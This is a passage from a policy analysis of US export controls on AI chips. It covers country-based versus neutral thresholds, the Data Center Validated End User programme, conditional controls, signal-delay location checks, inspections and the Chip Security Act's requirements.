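By then, Nvidia expects to have released Rubin, Rubin Ultra and possibly Feynman. Letting the ban expire would therefore work like Triolo's sliding scale, with Blackwell becoming available once it was well behind the frontier. Renewing it would keep the threshold fixed. The 18 months give Congress time to see how far Huawei has progressed, but Congress wouldn't have to base its decision on that progress or on the compute ratio.

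### Whether a threshold can be country-neutral

Like almost every American chip rule so far, all of these proposals depend on the buyer's country. A performance threshold mostly determines how strict a country-based rule is, so the two approaches are less opposed than people often suggest.

A ratio cap compares two countries, so it can't treat all countries alike. A fixed threshold could apply equally everywhere, but then a company in London would need the same licence as one in Shenzhen. Even the computer controls of the 1990s treated countries differently. In December 2003 the United States adopted a higher limit agreed by the Wassenaar countries and let exporters send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a licence, except to embargoed and sanctioned destinations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

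A neutral rule would also have to cover buyers inside the United States, because a developer there can train a dangerous model as easily as one abroad. Export law generally doesn't cover domestic sales, so Congress would have to pass a separate law. Since banks, hospitals and AI developers use the same Blackwell chips, the rule would probably have to apply to large clusters, whoever owned them.

Whether regulators could administer such a rule would depend on how large a cluster had to be before it needed a licence. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. The November rule's limit for Chinese users is 760 H100-equivalents. If every buyer of that many needed a licence, there could be up to 30,000 applications a year. By comparison, BIS expected the January rule to add about 100. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would produce at most 230 applications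 a year, but it would not cover a cluster of 16,000 chips, which could train Llama 3.1.

The choice also depends on the US government's goal. If it fears that anyone with enough computing power could build a dangerous model, it has good reason to apply the same limit to everyone, including American companies. But if it wants to stay ahead of China, a limit on everyone would slow the United States too.

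## Controls based on the buyer's conduct and on verification

A data centre in Malaysia needs the same licence for its chips however well it guards them. A conduct-based control would instead grant access to buyers who can prove where their chips are, who uses them and how they protect them. The US government introduced such a scheme in 2024, and the defence bill before Congress would require some of the same proof for most AI chips sold abroad.

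### The Data Center Validated End User programme

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run a Validated End User programme since 2007, which lets approved foreign companies receive listed goods without a separate licence for each shipment. On 30 September 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. Operators in China and other D:5 countries could not apply, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024). Exporters could send advanced chips to an approved operator, but only to the name and address on its authorisation.

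Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS promised a "thorough" review, which could cover an operator's customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who joins the programme. Approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

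Less than four months later, the AI Diffusion Rule divided the programme into a "universal" status for companies based in top-tier countries and a "national" status for most others. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the main exemption in the November 2026 rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its security.

Operators will pay for better security only if they expect the reward to last. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, although it did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions.

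### Conditional export controls

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, proposes rewarding the chip's design as well as the buyer's behavior. When he wrote, the Diffusion Rule still let a company in a middle-tier country buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. He would have cut that allowance to 200 in places where he suspected smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

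To earn the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that it could regularly check a chip's location, or that the chip would become much less useful in a forbidden place. The protection would also have to be costly to remove. Manufacturers would pay for the testing, since BIS lacks the staff and expertise. Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now all offer services that meet the standard.

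The lower allowance would mainly have given investigators more suspicious orders to notice. It would not have stopped smugglers by itself. Burga says a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so the 80 needed to buy 16,000 uncertified chips could have cost a few hundred thousand dollars, compared with about $400 million for the chips.

Burga would not offer China or Russia these benefits, because a determined government might defeat any protection on the chip. His proposal would not loosen any existing control. He writes that if officials later use such conditions to allow more exports, only allies and neutral countries that now face restrictions should benefit. BIS has since rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, but it could apply the same idea to the licences it now requires for Southeast Asia and Brazil.

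### Measuring location by signal delay

The location check that Burga considers ready for use relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, so that another machine can't answer in the chip's place, and measures the reply time, which limits how far away the chip can be.

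Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend and the equipment along the route adds delays.

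If a landmark server in Johor receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, and the chip could use up much of that time signing the number. Burga puts the method's realistic accuracy at tens to hundreds of miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to tell an approved data centre from a military laboratory in the same city.

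A smuggler can delay a chip's signal but can't make it travel faster than light, so rerouting the signal can't make a chip in Shenzhen pass for one in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that private fibre lines could reduce delays and make a chip seem to be elsewhere. That could defeat a check based on ordinary internet delays, but not one based on the speed of light. An attacker who extracts a chip's key or takes over a landmark server is a bigger problem.

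The simplest way to evade verification is to disconnect the chip. Burga replies that officials would notice when a chip stopped responding and could investigate. But chips also stop responding when they break. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips abroad would break each year. A smuggler could report stolen chips as broken unless operators had to hand over the broken ones.

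Engineers have tested a basic version of the method on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers and will reportedly be available first on Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so it helps honest owners keep track of their chips but does little against smugglers.

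### Inspections, records and customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated how reliably each would catch state-backed buyers, shell companies and brokers. The ratings are their own judgment, not test results. The table combines checks that work in similar ways.

| Check | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
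| Tracing export documents | Low | Forgery, and resale through many companies |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Cost, and staged displays |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Demanding the return of random chips | High | Needs a register of chips and secure premises abroad |
| Measuring signal delay | High | Misses chips in transit |
| Checking the customer's identity and owners | Medium | Incomplete company records |
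| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Convincing front companies |
| Auditing how much computing a cloud customer uses | Medium | Customers can divide work among providers |

Even the highly rated checks can fail. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried copied serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and whether the machines work.

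A random return request would be harder to stage. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of the owner's chips were missing, a request for 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Chips diverted to China could still be returned in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. But the owner would have to get a Chinese customer to pull the right chips out of running servers, possibly several times a year.

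Before a sale, the exporter checks the customer by collecting the buyer's registered name, owners, directors, addresses and intended use, then comparing them with government blacklists and company filings. An order far larger than the buyer's business needs is a warning sign. The exporter can also search commercial databases for hidden links to restricted companies, but will miss links that appear in no record. These checks also can't show what happens to the chips after the sale.

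BIS doesn't have enough staff to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving much of the work to accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for it and the other chip bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defence bill released on 8 December includes language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

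The act's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, set out detailed requirements in June in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), though the final wording may differ. His version would require the commerce secretary to report to Congress on possible methods within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill in late December, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027.

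Every covered data-centre chip exported after that would need a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had diverted it to an arms-embargoed country, or to another country the secretary chose. Despite the name, this need not be a feature of the chip. The secretary could accept:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another the secretary trusts, that it can account for all its chips
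- location checks by signal delay
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has occurred

The requirements could vary by region and by company. An American cloud company in Johor might only have to certify that it still controls its chips, while a Malaysian competitor might have to accept location checks. The secretary could also keep a register of each chip's location and user, and require companies to report tampering.

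Huizenga's text states that nothing in the act directs the secretary to require a kill switch, software that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware. The text does not ban such features, and it leaves the secretary's other legal powers intact. It also provides for reviews of stronger mechanisms after two years. The secretary could waive the requirements if they gave foreign competitors too much of an advantage.

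In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an earlier version of the bill called for "periodic" inspections, which operators could prepare for if they knew the dates. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and it also applies to Huizenga's text, which uses the same word. The secretary could fix this by making the inspections unannounced.

The act could eventually lead to conditional export controls. The secretary would have to advise Congress on whether to loosen the rules for countries that receive secured chips. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented "larger shipments" to partners as one of the benefits, but Huizenga's text requires only a recommendation.

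### Cost, trust and chips already sold

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

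Signal-delay checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Even the higher annual figure is about $2 for each of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more employees. That estimate excludes what companies would spend to meet export licence conditions, which could be much higher if officials rely on site visits.

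The security objection is that any feature that responds to outside requests gives hackers something to attack, and this risk is harder to quantify. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials decode them with legal authorisation. A year later the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the officials' access and keep the encryption. A location check gives outsiders much less access than Clipper did, because it sends the server a chip's identity and rough location but not the data on the chip.

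Buyers still have to trust that the software does only this and that no later update will make it do more. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in July 2025, before any American law required tracking. Letting independent experts examine the code might reassure Malaysia or Brazil, and a buyer who still distrusted the software could ask for inspections instead. Beijing is unlikely to be satisfied, especially if American law allows for stronger mechanisms later.

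New requirements would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already taken to China. Manufacturers could offer location software for some older chips, but the people running smuggled ones would not install it. A register would help more with older chips still in legal hands, because officials could check whether they stay there.

### Whether inspectors can work in China

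American officials already inspect some companies in China, but they need its commerce ministry to arrange the visits. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would restrict companies whose governments blocked a check for 60 days. China then allowed more visits, and that December BIS removed more than 20 Chinese companies from its list of buyers it could not verify. Beijing can evidently accept inspections when Chinese companies would otherwise lose access to American goods.

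Arranged visits to a few companies fall far short of reliably monitoring hundreds of thousands of chips. A ministry that schedules a visit can also warn the company. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because they focused on individual facilities. Inspectors in China could similarly find every licensed H200 in its proper place and learn nothing about smuggled chips in another building.

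Location software would not help much with the licensed chips either. Its main purpose is to show that a chip has not reached China, and these chips are already there.

### Whether conduct tests can replace country tests

In countries such as Malaysia, conduct tests could serve much of the purpose of country tests. An operator could accept location checks and random requests to return chips, disclose its owners, and let auditors examine its customer records. Someone would still have to investigate false records, but these measures would give BIS better evidence about the operator's chips than the country on a shipping label does.

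Evidence about the customer's purpose is much weaker. A cloud auditor can estimate a customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. If a customer ran 760 H200s at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days, the auditor would calculate about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the computation used to train Llama 3.1. The auditor could not tell from that total whether the customer was designing medicines or toxins. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most dangerous work, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

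An auditor who could read the customer's code and data would learn more, but few companies would allow that access. Even if a customer did, it could train a harmless-looking model under supervision and then adapt it for military use on other chips.

A company can also behave well for years and then receive an order from its government. BIS approved SMIC as one of its first five validated end users in 2007, then put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged ties to China's military. SMIC kept the equipment it had bought in between. If ByteDance passed every inspection until Chinese officials demanded the use of its H200s, its earlier record would be accurate but of little help. A good record therefore can't fully replace a test of whether a hostile government controls the buyer. The 2024 programme, Burga's proposal and the Chip Security Act all still treat countries such as China separately.

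Conduct tests are more useful when Chinese companies rent chips than when they own them, because a data centre operator in Johor can stop serving a tenant whose conduct changes.
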